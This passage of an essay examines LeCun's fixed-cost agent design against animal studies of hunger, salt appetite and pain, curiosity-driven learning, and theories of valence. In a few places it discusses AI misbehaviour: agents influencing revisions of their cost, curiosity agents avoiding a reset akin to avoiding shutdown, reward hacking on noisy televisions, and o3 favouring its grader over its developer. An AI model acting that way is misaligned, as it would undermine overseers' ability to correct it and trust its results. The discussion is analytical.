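A designer could fix only the cost terms that sensors can measure well, such as heat and collision force, and leave the rest open to correction. LeCun's critic already provides a trainable part of the cost, and in 2019 he thought such a part would let people teach an agent to behave properly. Under this design, a robot's treatment of people would depend largely on terms that people could revise, and the robot might have reasons to influence those revisions.

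## What pain, hunger and curiosity show

LeCun's case for a built-in cost relies on a comparison with animals. He compares the output of the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and the critic's forecasts of bad and good outcomes to fear and elation. He concludes that an agent with both parts would have "the equivalent of emotions", meaning that the parts would serve the same function as emotions. This could be true even if the agent felt nothing.

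Experiments can test parts of this comparison. If hunger works like an intrinsic cost, it should be unpleasant, and an animal should act to end it. If fear works like a trained critic, it should change only when the animal learns from new experience.

### Hunger

AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, are a mouse's closest equivalent to a low-battery sensor. They become active when the body is short of energy. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when researchers activate these neurons, and mice without working AgRP neurons stop eating.

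In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) tested whether activity in hunger neurons is unpleasant. Mice avoided having these neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibiting them. Activating neurons that promote thirst also taught mice avoidance. On this evidence, hunger is an unpleasant signal and animals learn to do whatever reduces it, which is very close to LeCun's account.

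The timing of the signal is harder to reconcile with a simple cost. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded AgRP neurons in mice that had fasted overnight. Activity began to fall as soon as a food pellet appeared, and on average 96% of the fall occurred before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered activity by 54%, compared with 37% for ordinary food. Activity fell by 39% within two minutes even when the mice could see and smell the peanut butter but not eat it.

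If the robot vacuum's battery cost worked this way, most of the cost would vanish when the robot saw its dock, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would have little reason to drive onto the contacts. A longer planning horizon would help. The neurons became active again after the researchers took the food away, so an animal that looked further ahead could still lower its total cost by eating.

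A signal that falls before the body has received any energy looks like a forecast. LeCun's design puts forecasts in the critic and the body's condition in the intrinsic cost, but AgRP neurons seem to combine the two. Experience also affects the signal. Mice that had never encountered chocolate responded to it on the first trial, but more than twice as fast by the fourth. More recently, *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* identified another group of neurons that respond to food smells and reduce eating.

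If the hunger neurons are nearly quiet by the first bite, something else has to keep the mouse eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) activated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, stopped, and then provided food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after an overnight fast. Even one minute of activation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour wait for food reduced the effect only modestly.

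The same experimenters then let mice press a lever that turned their own hunger neurons on. Mice that had trained with food in the cage pressed it eagerly, and kept pressing in a test without food. Mice that had trained without food pressed no more than control animals whose neurons didn't respond to the light. Mice also wouldn't press a lever to turn the neurons off, as Betley and colleagues had found before. Chen and colleagues conclude that hunger motivates eating by making food more rewarding. In another test, they activated the neurons before giving mice the less preferred of two flavoured gels. After four days, the mice preferred that gel.

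A 2021 review, *Obesity*, describes the question as still controversial and suggests that hunger may be aversive without food and rewarding with it. A single cost function could have both properties. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | No food | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry | 2 | −4 |

Becoming hungry raises the cost by 2 when there is no food and lowers it by 3 when the animal is eating. An animal with this cost would avoid hunger in an empty cage but might seek it before a meal, as people do when they skip lunch before a feast. If the cost were a sum of separate terms for hunger and eating, becoming hungry would change it by the same amount in both cases. LeCun's design could include the table as one term, but "hungry" would have to mean "recently hungry", because the neurons are quiet by the time the mouse eats. A robot vacuum with such a term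 might have a reason to run down its battery before docking.

Thirst fits LeCun's comparison better. Activating thirst neurons while water was available made mice lick 508 times on average, compared with 3 for controls, but activating them for an hour beforehand had no effect on later drinking. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that animals drink to end an unpleasant signal. A single cost formula for every bodily need would therefore model an animal poorly.

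### A lever that predicts salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested twelve rats in a situation where a critic's forecast, learned from past costs, would be wrong. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the chamber, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats soon turned away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

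After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that produce a strong appetite for it. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffing and nibbling the metal. They responded to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. After several days with free access to salt, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

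A stored value can't explain the first approach. Suppose a rat has learned a value of −1 for the salt lever. It hasn't tasted the solution since the injections, so the value is still −1. If that value controlled its behavior, the rat would back away until it had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant.

Now suppose that the rat predicts a salty taste and evaluates the prediction by its body's current needs. Let the ideal sodium level be 10, and let one squirt add 4. A rat at 10 would rise to 14, which is 4 away from the ideal. A rat at 5 would rise to 9, which reduces its distance from the ideal from 5 to 1. Both rats follow the same rule, to stay close to 10, but the squirt is bad for the first and good for the second. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite by adding this kind of drive to a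 reinforcement learning agent.

Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which combines a learned value r with a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body and brain. Leaving out later rewards, the cue's pull is

r + log κ

When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and κ rises to 20, the pull becomes −1 + 3 = 2. But the same κ would also raise the third lever's pull from 0 to 3, and the rats ignored that lever. κ therefore has to apply specifically to salt, so the rat must remember that the lever predicts salt as well as how bad the salt was. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats used a memory of the salty taste.

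This supports the fixed-cost half of LeCun's comparison and counts against the critic half. A fixed function that evaluates predicted states, including the state of the body, can evaluate salt correctly the first time the body runs short of it. A trained critic could take the sodium level as an input, but it would have no examples from a salt-deprived body and could easily be wrong. If an animal's fear of a cue were only a critic's forecast, the rats should have stayed away from the cue.

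Rats don't behave like full planners either. In earlier experiments, which Robinson and Berridge cite, rats with a new appetite for salt didn't choose actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted it with the new appetite. LeCun's planner would have chosen those actions at once. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue explains why their own experiment turned out differently. Other researchers have found that salt-deprived rats press more on a lever closely associated with salt, so the boundary between reacting to a cue and choosing an action isn't sharp.

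### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, usually caused by brain damage, in which people respond strangely to things that would normally hurt. Some patients laugh when a doctor pricks them, and hold out a hand to be pricked again. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the clinical reports, including one of a patient who said "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

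In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues measured the electric current at which three of these patients first reported pain and the current at which they could no longer tolerate it. The patients reported pain at 5.1 milliamperes on average, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects. Their endurance, which depends on the gap between those two points, was more than 600% greater than the controls'. They seem to have detected the stimulus at nearly the usual strength but felt little urge to stop it.

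An engineer could put a robot vacuum in a similar condition by deleting the heat term from its cost function. Its state estimate would still show a hot casing, but its planner would choose the same routes as if the casing were cool. The philosopher Nikola Grahek understood asymbolia in roughly this way. He held that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasantness that moves people to act, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation.

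The engineer could also leave the heat term unchanged and give zero weight to every term that concerns the robot's own body. The heat term would still output a 2, but it would not affect the planner's choices. *What pain asymbolia really shows* (Klein, 2015) describes something closer to this case. It argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, so their indifference comes from a change in them and not from a missing part of the pain.

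Berthier's patients also failed to react properly when someone threatened to slap or punch them or moved a needle towards their eyes. Klein's reading explains this easily, since a threat involves no pain yet. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because the damage usually affects an area whose neurons respond to both visible threats and painful stimuli, so Grahek could attribute both failures to that damage.

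Griffith and Kind doubt that patients with asymbolia feel pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 study repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many patients also had trouble understanding or producing language, which makes their answers unreliable. Griffith and Kind recommend that philosophers stop using asymbolia as evidence about the nature of pain until better reports exist, but they accept that the patients can distinguish stimuli that normally hurt from stimuli that don't. Detecting these stimuli without being motivated by them is enough for the comparison with a robot, whether or not the patients feel pain.

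*Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Aydede's review of Grahek's book of the same name, describes something like the opposite case, a man with damage to the brain areas that process touch. When researchers heated his left hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it, but he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "intense pain". This is only one patient, and he may have felt ordinary pain that he couldn't locate or describe.

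LeCun's cost module outputs a single number, which has no location or quality. By itself, that number is more like this man's discomfort than the pain of a burnt finger. A robot has to consult its representation of the state to work out that its casing is the problem. Any equivalent of pain in an agent therefore has to include the detected condition, the cost and the planner's use of the cost. Damage to any one of these could leave the others working.

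People born unable to feel pain are a good argument for LeCun's choice to build the cost in. Aydede notes that their other senses still register cuts, blows and very warm surfaces, and that they can learn which sensations signal harm. Many nevertheless suffer serious injuries early in life, and most don't live past their twenties. Knowing what causes damage doesn't protect them as well as pain would, because pain makes damage hard to ignore.

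### Curiosity has no fixed score

Curiosity is also on LeCun's list, but it can't be a fixed cost on states of the world.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use a common formula. The agent tries to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the squared error:

r(t) = ‖f(x(t), a(t)) − φ(x(t+1))‖²

Here x is an observation, a is an action, φ (phi) converts an observation into a set of numbers, and f is the learned predictor.

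Suppose the robot vacuum enters the nursery for the first time and predicts a dust level of 0.2. The actual level is 0.8, so its reward is 0.6² = 0.36. On its next visit the dust is again 0.8, but the robot now predicts 0.7, so its reward is only 0.01. A second robot that had never seen the nursery would still get 0.36 there. A function that takes only the room's condition as input must give the same score each time, so it cannot reproduce these rewards.

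The designer can hard-wire the rule because its formula never changes, even though f does. A designer could preserve LeCun's definition by counting the robot's predictor as part of the state, much as adding a record of the past allows a cost to express promises. The cost module would then need access to the predictor, and the planner would need to forecast how the robot's knowledge will change as it learns.

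Prediction error is also hard to use in planning. When the robot imagines entering the nursery, the observation it imagines is its own prediction, so the error is zero and every imagined room seems equally uninteresting. Plan2Explore avoids this problem by rewarding disagreement between predictors instead of error.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no game score during training and no signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, agents using one way of computing φ scored higher than an agent that moved at random. With a randomly chosen φ that never changed, the figure was 70%. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers make games so that players see new things as they progress, so exploring often raises the score. In some games it doesn't, and a curious agent can do worse than a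 random one.

These agents also learned to stay alive, though nobody gave them a drive to survive. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing brings back the full wall. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so losing earns little curiosity reward, and the agent learned to avoid it. This is a harmless instance of Byrnes's worry that a curious agent would have reasons to avoid a shutdown.

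### Noisy televisions

An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can collect it indefinitely by watching a television that shows random static, because the static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulated maze by letting the agent control a television, which it could operate to earn reward without getting any further in the maze.

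*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy TV problem and an early solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. He proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift in curiosity from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand.

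*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared Schmidhuber's two rules in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells were predictable. Each of the others produced 200 new random binary digits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's world model predicted the learnable half:

| Schmidhuber's rule | Average error on the predictable cells |
|---|---|
| Original rule, rewarding error | 7.1 |
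| Revised rule, rewarding improvement | 2.9 |

Guessing 0.5 for each of 200 binary digits gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.1. The agent with the original rule therefore did no better in the predictable half than if it had guessed 0.5 for every digit.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a newer version of the improvement rule. Their reward is

r(t) = (expected log error before the latest update) − (log error after it)

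If the error on static is 0.25 before and after an update, the reward is 0. If the error on the nursery falls from 0.36 to 0.09, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A second network estimates the earlier error, because comparing two individual predictions can give a negative reward by chance even when the model has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. In their experiments, agents with this reward explored more of a simulated maze and earned higher scores in noisy Atari games than agents using rival methods.

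Another remedy uses reward shaping. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the static as reward hacking and suggests using the prediction error as a potential. The agent then gains reward when it turns towards the television, loses the same amount when it turns away, and earns nothing further while it keeps watching.

A curious agent that earns reward from static learns nothing, whereas a hungry animal that eats does relieve its hunger. The agent correctly followed its original, fixed rule, but that rule was a poor proxy for learning. Only changing the rule could fix the problem, and LeCun's ban on outside modification would prevent that change.

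### Evaluations that evolve

An animal's brain treats hunger as bad without having learned to. Evolution is the most likely explanation, and simulations have shown how it could produce this response.

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of plants, predators and simple agents. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One scored the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned to favour those that led to better scores. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited the networks with small random changes. No one specified which situations should score well. An agent whose inherited scores favoured walking towards predators learned to do so and rarely left descendants. Populations with both learning and evolution tended to last longer than those with only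 one.

As in LeCun's design, the evaluation is fixed and the behaviour is learned, but natural selection sets the evaluation instead of a designer. An evaluation can be selected without resembling the thing it serves. Singh, Lewis and Barto demonstrated this in 2009 by testing many possible reward functions and keeping those whose agents scored highest on a separate measure of fitness.

In one of their simulations, fitness depended only on how often the agent was not hungry. Food was in one corner of a grid and water in another, and a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The best reward functions penalised thirst as well as hunger, although thirst affected fitness only by preventing the agent from eating. An agent rewarded only for satisfying its hunger gets nothing when it drinks, so it has to learn that a drink many steps earlier made a meal possible. If thirst is penalised too, drinking improves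 the agent's reward immediately, which makes it easier to learn to drink.

Another simulation contained boxes that held no food during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with those rewards practised on empty boxes, which an observer might call play, and could already open them when the food appeared.

The advantage depends on the agent's limitations. An agent that knew its world perfectly and could plan without limit would need only the fitness measure, because it could work out when to drink. The extra rewards help an agent that has a short life and learns slowly. LeCun's designer is in a similar position. If the owner wants clean floors, a cost that counts only dirt may produce a worse cleaner than one that also penalises a low battery or rewards practice at climbing over rugs. But the best extra terms depend on how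 the robot learns and where it operates. A fixed cost would keep rewarding the vacuum for practising on rugs after it had mastered them, which would waste time.

### Agents with needs

Recent work gives artificial agents needs of their own, and it doesn't always treat a need as one more cost to add up. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) computes a motivational signal from low energy and time pressure:

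M = ξ₁·(1 − b) + ξ₂·τ

where b is the energy level, τ (tau) is the time pressure, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) are weights. With both weights at 0.5 and a time pressure of 0.2, M is 0.2 at 80% charge and 0.5 at 20%. The first part has the same form as the robot vacuum's battery cost. The agent uses M to adjust how it learns and decides, and as M rises, a growing penalty discourages inefficient or energy-hungry behaviour. A low battery therefore changes how much other things matter, as hunger did in the 2016 experiments with mice.

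An agent can also keep its needs separate. Yoshida and colleagues cite a model in which a different sub-agent learns to satisfy each need, and the sub-agents compete over the next action. LeCun's planner instead adds the needs together before it compares plans.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) bears on LeCun's hope of building empathy into agents. Its simulated agents earn reward by bringing their own internal state closer to a setpoint, and a run-down agent is less able to look after itself. Being able to observe a partner's internal state wasn't enough to make an agent help. Agents helped only when a partner's distress also disturbed their own internal state. LeCun's term for the pain of nearby people would create a link of this kind, but a robot might reduce the disturbance as well by leaving the room as by helping.

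## Where normative content comes from

The cost of 2 that makes the robot vacuum avoid the oven could mean that heat is bad or that the robot should cool down, or it could be just a quantity with no further meaning. Whether it gives the robot a reason to avoid heat is a separate question. In people, too, the cause of a value is distinct from its content, and from whether it gives them a reason to act. Evolution probably explains why many people fear snakes, but a zookeeper still has to decide whether a particular snake is worth fearing.

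### An argument from Hume

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, apply this point about logic to learning, to argue against the view that the mind starts as a general-purpose learner with no inborn content.

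1. The value of an outcome is not a property of the outside world. One animal cares for an infant, another wants to eat it, a parasite lives on it, and a fourth animal has to walk round it.
2. Value is therefore missing from what the senses deliver.
3. A learner without built-in content, whether it uses logic, association or induction, can only extract patterns that are in its input.
4. Such a learner could therefore never come to value anything.
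5. Animals do value things, so some of their valuations must come from how they are built.

A world model with no cost function illustrates the fourth step. It might predict perfectly that the casing will reach 90 degrees by the oven and stay at 30 in the hall. More data would improve those predictions without making the robot prefer 30. V-JEPA 2-AC likewise had no preference among the outcomes it predicted until an experimenter gave it a photograph of the goal.

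Hume's point is about inference, but people can come to value something without inferring that they should. A drug or a brain injury, for example, can change someone's tastes. Such changes would be accidents, though, and animals come to value food, safety and their offspring too reliably for accidents to explain it.

The argument shows that something must be built in, but not how much. Tooby and colleagues say the real debate is over the size of this core, and they expect it to be large because a standard that works for one kind of choice fails for another. Flavour, for example, is a useful standard for choosing food but not for choosing friends. They add that a built-in valuation needs at least a crude built-in concept. To fear snakes, an animal needs a way to recognise them and judge their distance, and a rule for how much worse a near snake is than a distant one.

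They also cite a 1965 finding that children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders, the dark and skeletons, but rarely cars, stoves or stairs, which are much more likely to hurt them. A general-purpose learner should have learned to fear the local dangers. This is decent evidence that the fear of snakes is innate, but storybooks are full of wild animals and skeletons, so children may have learned some of these fears from other people.

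A smaller core is possible. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) holds that goals can emerge in agents without specific drives, such as those that seek empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. In a fully predictable world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If a charged vacuum can reach eight places in the next few steps, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. With a flat battery it can reach only the place it is in, so its empowerment is 0. A vacuum that seeks empowerment would therefore keep itself charged without a built-in cost on low battery. Such an agent still has a built-in preference, so it is no counterexample to the fifth step, but the preference isn't specifically about food, snakes or batteries. Empowerment would less easily explain why a parent gives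 up so many options for a child.

Tooby and colleagues also think a single number is only a small part of motivation. An animal can't be in two places at once, so its brain has to put fear, disgust and irritation on one scale before it can choose. The scale has to measure how much outcomes differ in value as well as rank them, because the animal should switch plans when the odds change. They argue that economists and learning theorists mistake this last step for the whole of motivation and neglect the machinery that turns a situation into a number. LeCun's design is open to the same criticism. He specifies in detail how to add and minimise the terms, but describes the social terms in only a few phrases.

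### Drives and goals

In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes how a built-in core could spread to everything else a person cares about. He uses "valence" for a number that the brain assigns to each thought. If the thought of getting up has a positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, another thought replaces it.

A thought's valence has two sources. An innate drive can set it directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise, the brain uses a learned guess, based on the valence of similar thoughts in the past and what usually followed them. Someone who often sees a "like" after opening Twitter comes to find opening it attractive.

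The drive and the guess in Byrnes's model correspond roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic, but they combine differently. If the fixed part gives a state a cost of 2 and the learned part gives it 0.5, LeCun's module adds them to get 2.5. In Byrnes's model, the drive overrides the guess, so the result is 2.

Byrnes claims that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives. He describes a drive as a circuit that sends a certain signal under certain conditions, not as a goal. People build goals, such as getting out of debt, from concepts they have learned, and no gene refers to debt. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly argues that artificial agents that plan ahead usually have a goal, but that this goal is usually not to maximise their reward signal.

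A goal can therefore come from a drive without being about that drive. Someone may take up medicine because her parents admired doctors, and years later want her patients to recover whether or not anyone admires her for it. Without this distinction, an account based on built-in rewards faces an objection that de Font-Reaulx (2026) raises in the talk slides *Evidentialism about Reward*. If people ultimately pursue only reward signals from things like food, sex and safety, then love and science are merely ways of getting those signals.

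The opposite view, that reward consists in achieving the goals a person has acquired, faces a regress. De Font-Reaulx points out that acquiring a new final goal looks like learning, and learning needs a target. On this view, the target would have to come from a goal the person already has. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories on which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one. That stops the regress for hunger, since a body can inherit a setpoint for glucose, but not for an acquired goal such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, for which nobody inherits a setpoint.

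Byrnes's claim that *all* valence comes from drives is stronger than his model supports. When no drive intervenes, the brain's guess about valence becomes the actual valence, and the brain then learns from that. If a child's brain happens to start with a guess of 0.3 for the moon, the actual valence is also 0.3, the error is zero, and the guess doesn't change. A liking for the moon could therefore persist even though no drive ever produced it. Such likings would probably be weak, and any drive that did respond to the moon would overwhelm them.

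### Learning what other people value

People also acquire values from one another, which casts doubt on the second step of the argument from Hume. Even if value isn't a physical property, children are surrounded by people who frown, praise, warn and explain, and a general-purpose learner could extract patterns from that behavior.

But it would extract only facts about what other people value. An anthropologist may learn to predict exactly which foods a community will call unclean and still eat them. Byrnes gives the example of someone who insists that trousers must have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise they would have an odd number. The listener understands the rule but has no reason to care about it. A claim that some principle would bring justice to the oppressed is more persuasive because the listener already cares about that.

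Copying other people's valuations is also unreliable, because many valuations depend on who holds them. Tooby and colleagues note that the same man is one person's husband and another's father. A daughter who copied her mother's attraction to him would make a serious mistake. A learner has to copy some judgements, adjust others to its own position and ignore the rest. Either that sorting is built in, or the learner has some other standard for judging the results.

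Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes how a modest built-in basis might be enough to produce a person's values. A child enjoys company and displays of athletic skill. He watches the Detroit Lions with his father and friends, and eventually a Lions victory is rewarding in itself. He learns this attachment, but it depends on tastes that evolution supplied. On this account, the built-in core has to make other people matter to a person, but it doesn't have to list everything that person will value.

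Language models are a harder test because, before any further training, their only objective is to predict the next piece of text, and this objective has no moral content. But the text contains millions of moral judgements, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too.

Suppose an engineer connects such a model to the robot vacuum. For each plan, the model estimates the probability p that people would disapprove, and the planner adds w·p to the cost. When w is 1, the robot avoids plans that people would probably disapprove of. When w is 0, it ignores their opinion, and when w is −1, it seeks out the plans they are most likely to disapprove of. The predictions are equally accurate in all three cases, so the robot's response to disapproval depends on the weight the engineer chose, not on how well the model predicts it.

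A language model can also act without a separate planner. If it learned to write by imitating people who refuse to deceive their friends, it may also refuse, without anyone setting a weight for that. Butlin (2022), in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, would deny that such a model is an agent. He argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, and so produces systems that use the effects of their outputs to do well over a whole interaction. Supervised learning, which includes learning to predict text, lacks this sensitivity. By this criterion, a model trained only on text isn't moved by the judgements it reproduces, but one also trained by reinforcement learning might be.

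The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest a more direct test: changing what a model believes about someone's judgement and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The late o3 model had learned what both its grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted, but the grader's preference influenced its behaviour far more. A similar experiment could distinguish a model that merely knows that people condemn lying from one whose honesty depends on that condemnation. It would miss a third kind, which stays honest whatever it believes about people's opinions and which many people would consider the most honest.

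### Commands and evaluations

A heat sensor's reading describes the temperature of the casing. The main theories of pain differ over whether a pain's content is also a description, or instead an evaluation or a command.

Klein defends the simplest command theory. In *Imperativism* (2015), a summary of his book *What the Body Commands*, he proposes that every pain has the form

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

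where B is a part of the body, E is a kind of action and P is a measure of urgency. The ache of a sprained ankle amounts to a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight. A person can obey or disobey a command, but it can't be true or false. Klein uses this to explain phantom pain, in which someone feels pain in a missing limb. The pain isn't false, but it misleads, like an order to close the door in a room that has none. Bain (2017), in a review of the book, notes that Klein places pain within a general account of "homeostatic sensations", the feelings that help to keep the body in order.

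Klein's theory covers where a pain is and what it requires, but Carruthers (2023) points out in *On Valence* that Klein admits he has no theory of why pain feels bad. The rival theories are mostly about this badness, or more broadly about valence, which is what makes any experience pleasant or unpleasant. Manolo Martínez proposed in 2011 that an unpleasant experience commands less of something in the world, such as the damage to a hand. Carruthers and Bain hold that it represents the damage as bad. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, hold that an unpleasant experience commands less of itself.

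Barlassina, in *Valence*, argues against the evaluative theory with the example of two doctors who look at the same terrible neck injury. Both represent it as bad for the patient, but the kind doctor finds the sight unpleasant and the sadist enjoys it, so representing the injury as bad can't be what makes the experience unpleasant. He also gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps milk while knowing that nothing has damaged their mouth. He argues that if the burning were only a claim about damage, knowing the claim to be false should stop them from drinking the milk. But perceptions often persist even when people know they are false, as when people duck because an object flies at them in a 3D film.

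Carruthers argues that if an unpleasant feeling were a command for less of an experience, people would look away from a horrible road accident, yet it draws their eyes. This isn't decisive, because curiosity could outweigh the command, just as a marathon runner's ambition outweighs the unpleasantness of going on. His stronger argument concerns the function of valence. Someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. The disgust tracks something that was probably bad for the body, and this tracking explains why animals evolved to rely on such feelings. On the usual theories of how brain states get their content, the feeling therefore represents adaptive value, meaning what has tended to help or harm an animal's survival and reproduction.

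*Values, Valence, and Alignment* objects that deriving valence's content from values explains the simple by the complex. On its account, brains construct values by adding up valence signals, so valence can't get its content from values that already exist. The objection is stronger against a theory on which valence represents goodness in general than against one on which it represents adaptive value, since poison was bad for animals before any animal had feelings about it.

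### What the number 2 could mean

Each theory suggests a different content for the vacuum's heat cost:

| Theory | Content of the pain of a burnt hand | Closest content for a heat cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Command to protect the body | Keep this skin from contact, urgently! | An urgency of 2, but no body part or action |
| Command about the world | Less of this damage! | Less heat! |
| Evaluation | This damage is bad | Heat is bad, to degree 2 |
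| Command about the experience | Less of this experience! | Less of this cost! |

The number is consistent with every row of the table, so any difference between the rows has to come from how the robot uses the number. A robot that would edit its own cost function to get lower numbers behaves as though the last row were right. LeCun's planner would avoid the heat without editing the function, so "Less heat!" or "heat is bad" is a better description of its cost.

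Choosing between those two is harder. An evaluation can be mistaken. On Carruthers's theory, an animal that enjoys a sweet food that provides no energy is wrong about what is good for it. The vacuum's 2 can be mistaken only by some standard other than the cost function itself. The engineer's purpose could be that standard. If the engineer meant to protect the motor, and the motor can easily stand the heat, then 2 is too high. But then the number is right or wrong only relative to what the engineer wanted.

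Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, propose two rules of thumb for telling commands from descriptions. A state is more like a command if it carries more information about what the agent will do than about the world, and if it arises nearer to action than to sensation. For example, the sight of a tree carries much information about the tree and very little about what the viewer will do next, whereas an instruction to move a hand carries much more about the coming movement than about the world.

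The vacuum's cost is a description by the first rule. Suppose its battery has ten levels, from 10% to 100%, and its casing is either hot or cool, with all twenty combinations equally likely. Each combination has a different cost, from 0 to 0.9 when the casing is cool and from 2 to 2.9 when it is hot. The cost therefore identifies the robot's condition completely, so it carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about that condition. If the robot has three plans to choose from, no signal can carry more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits about its choice.

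The result changes as the designer adds terms. If a cost for a nearby person's distress also runs from 0 to 0.9, a cool robot's total of 0.9 could come from ten combinations of low battery and distress. Once the planner has added up each plan's costs, the totals together determine what the robot does. The costs of single states therefore look like descriptions, and the plan totals, which a robot also needs, look more like commands.

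Martínez and Barlassina think the rules favour commands in people. They cite a 1976 experiment in which volunteers rated how pleasant a warm or cold stimulus felt. Overheated people found a cold stimulus pleasant and chilled people found it unpleasant, so the rating revealed almost nothing about the temperature of either the stimulus or the body. An evaluative theorist can answer that the feeling represents how good the combination is. Martínez and Barlassina object that "cold when hot, or warm when cold" is an artificial, disjunctive property. But it isn't disjunctive if the body has a setpoint, because both cases bring the body closer to its normal temperature, just as salt brought Robinson and Berridge's rats closer to their normal sodium level. The experiment therefore doesn't favour commands as clearly as Martínez and Barlassina suggest.

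A teaching signal may also differ in content from the evaluation it trains. Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that the error signals in reward learning are about other representations. If the critic forecasts a cost of 0.5 and the cost turns out to be 0.9, the error of 0.4 concerns the forecast, and only indirectly the battery. De Font-Reaulx goes further and treats reward itself as evidence of what the mind is really trying to achieve, which he calls basic value, much as an image on the retina is evidence of distance. A person who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite, because the label is evidence too. Pressing a button that produces reward would be like creating an optical illusion on purpose. The proposal explains why people can distrust their own pleasures. But de Font-Reaulx acknowledges that if the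 signals mislead systematically, as sweetness would for someone whose basic value was healthy eating, learning from them alone will never correct the mistake.

### The smoker's urge

A reason can be whatever led someone to act, or it can be something that counts in favour of acting. If a man opens a letter because he believes it is addressed to him, his belief explains what he did even if he was wrong and had no right to open it. Butlin (2024), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning agents that search ahead with a model may reasonably count as acting for reasons. This is plausible in the first sense, but it leaves open whether anything counts in favour of what the agent does.

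Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) gives a theory of desire that doesn't rely on the second sense. On this theory, wanting something for its own sake means that representing it drives reward learning, which strengthens whatever led up to it. Pleasure and a tendency to act are normal effects of a desire but don't define it. If the vacuum's intrinsic cost trains a critic, then, the robot may have something like desires. Oddly, it would lose them if an engineer switched off all learning, because nothing would function as a reward any more, even though the planner would still steer away from the oven.

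People sometimes disown their desires. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of smoking has a strong positive valence when it brings the taste and feel of a cigarette to mind. But the smoker also notices that the urge to smoke keeps getting in the way of quitting, so the thought of *having the urge* acquires a negative valence. Which thought has more influence depends partly on what the smoker is attending to at the time.

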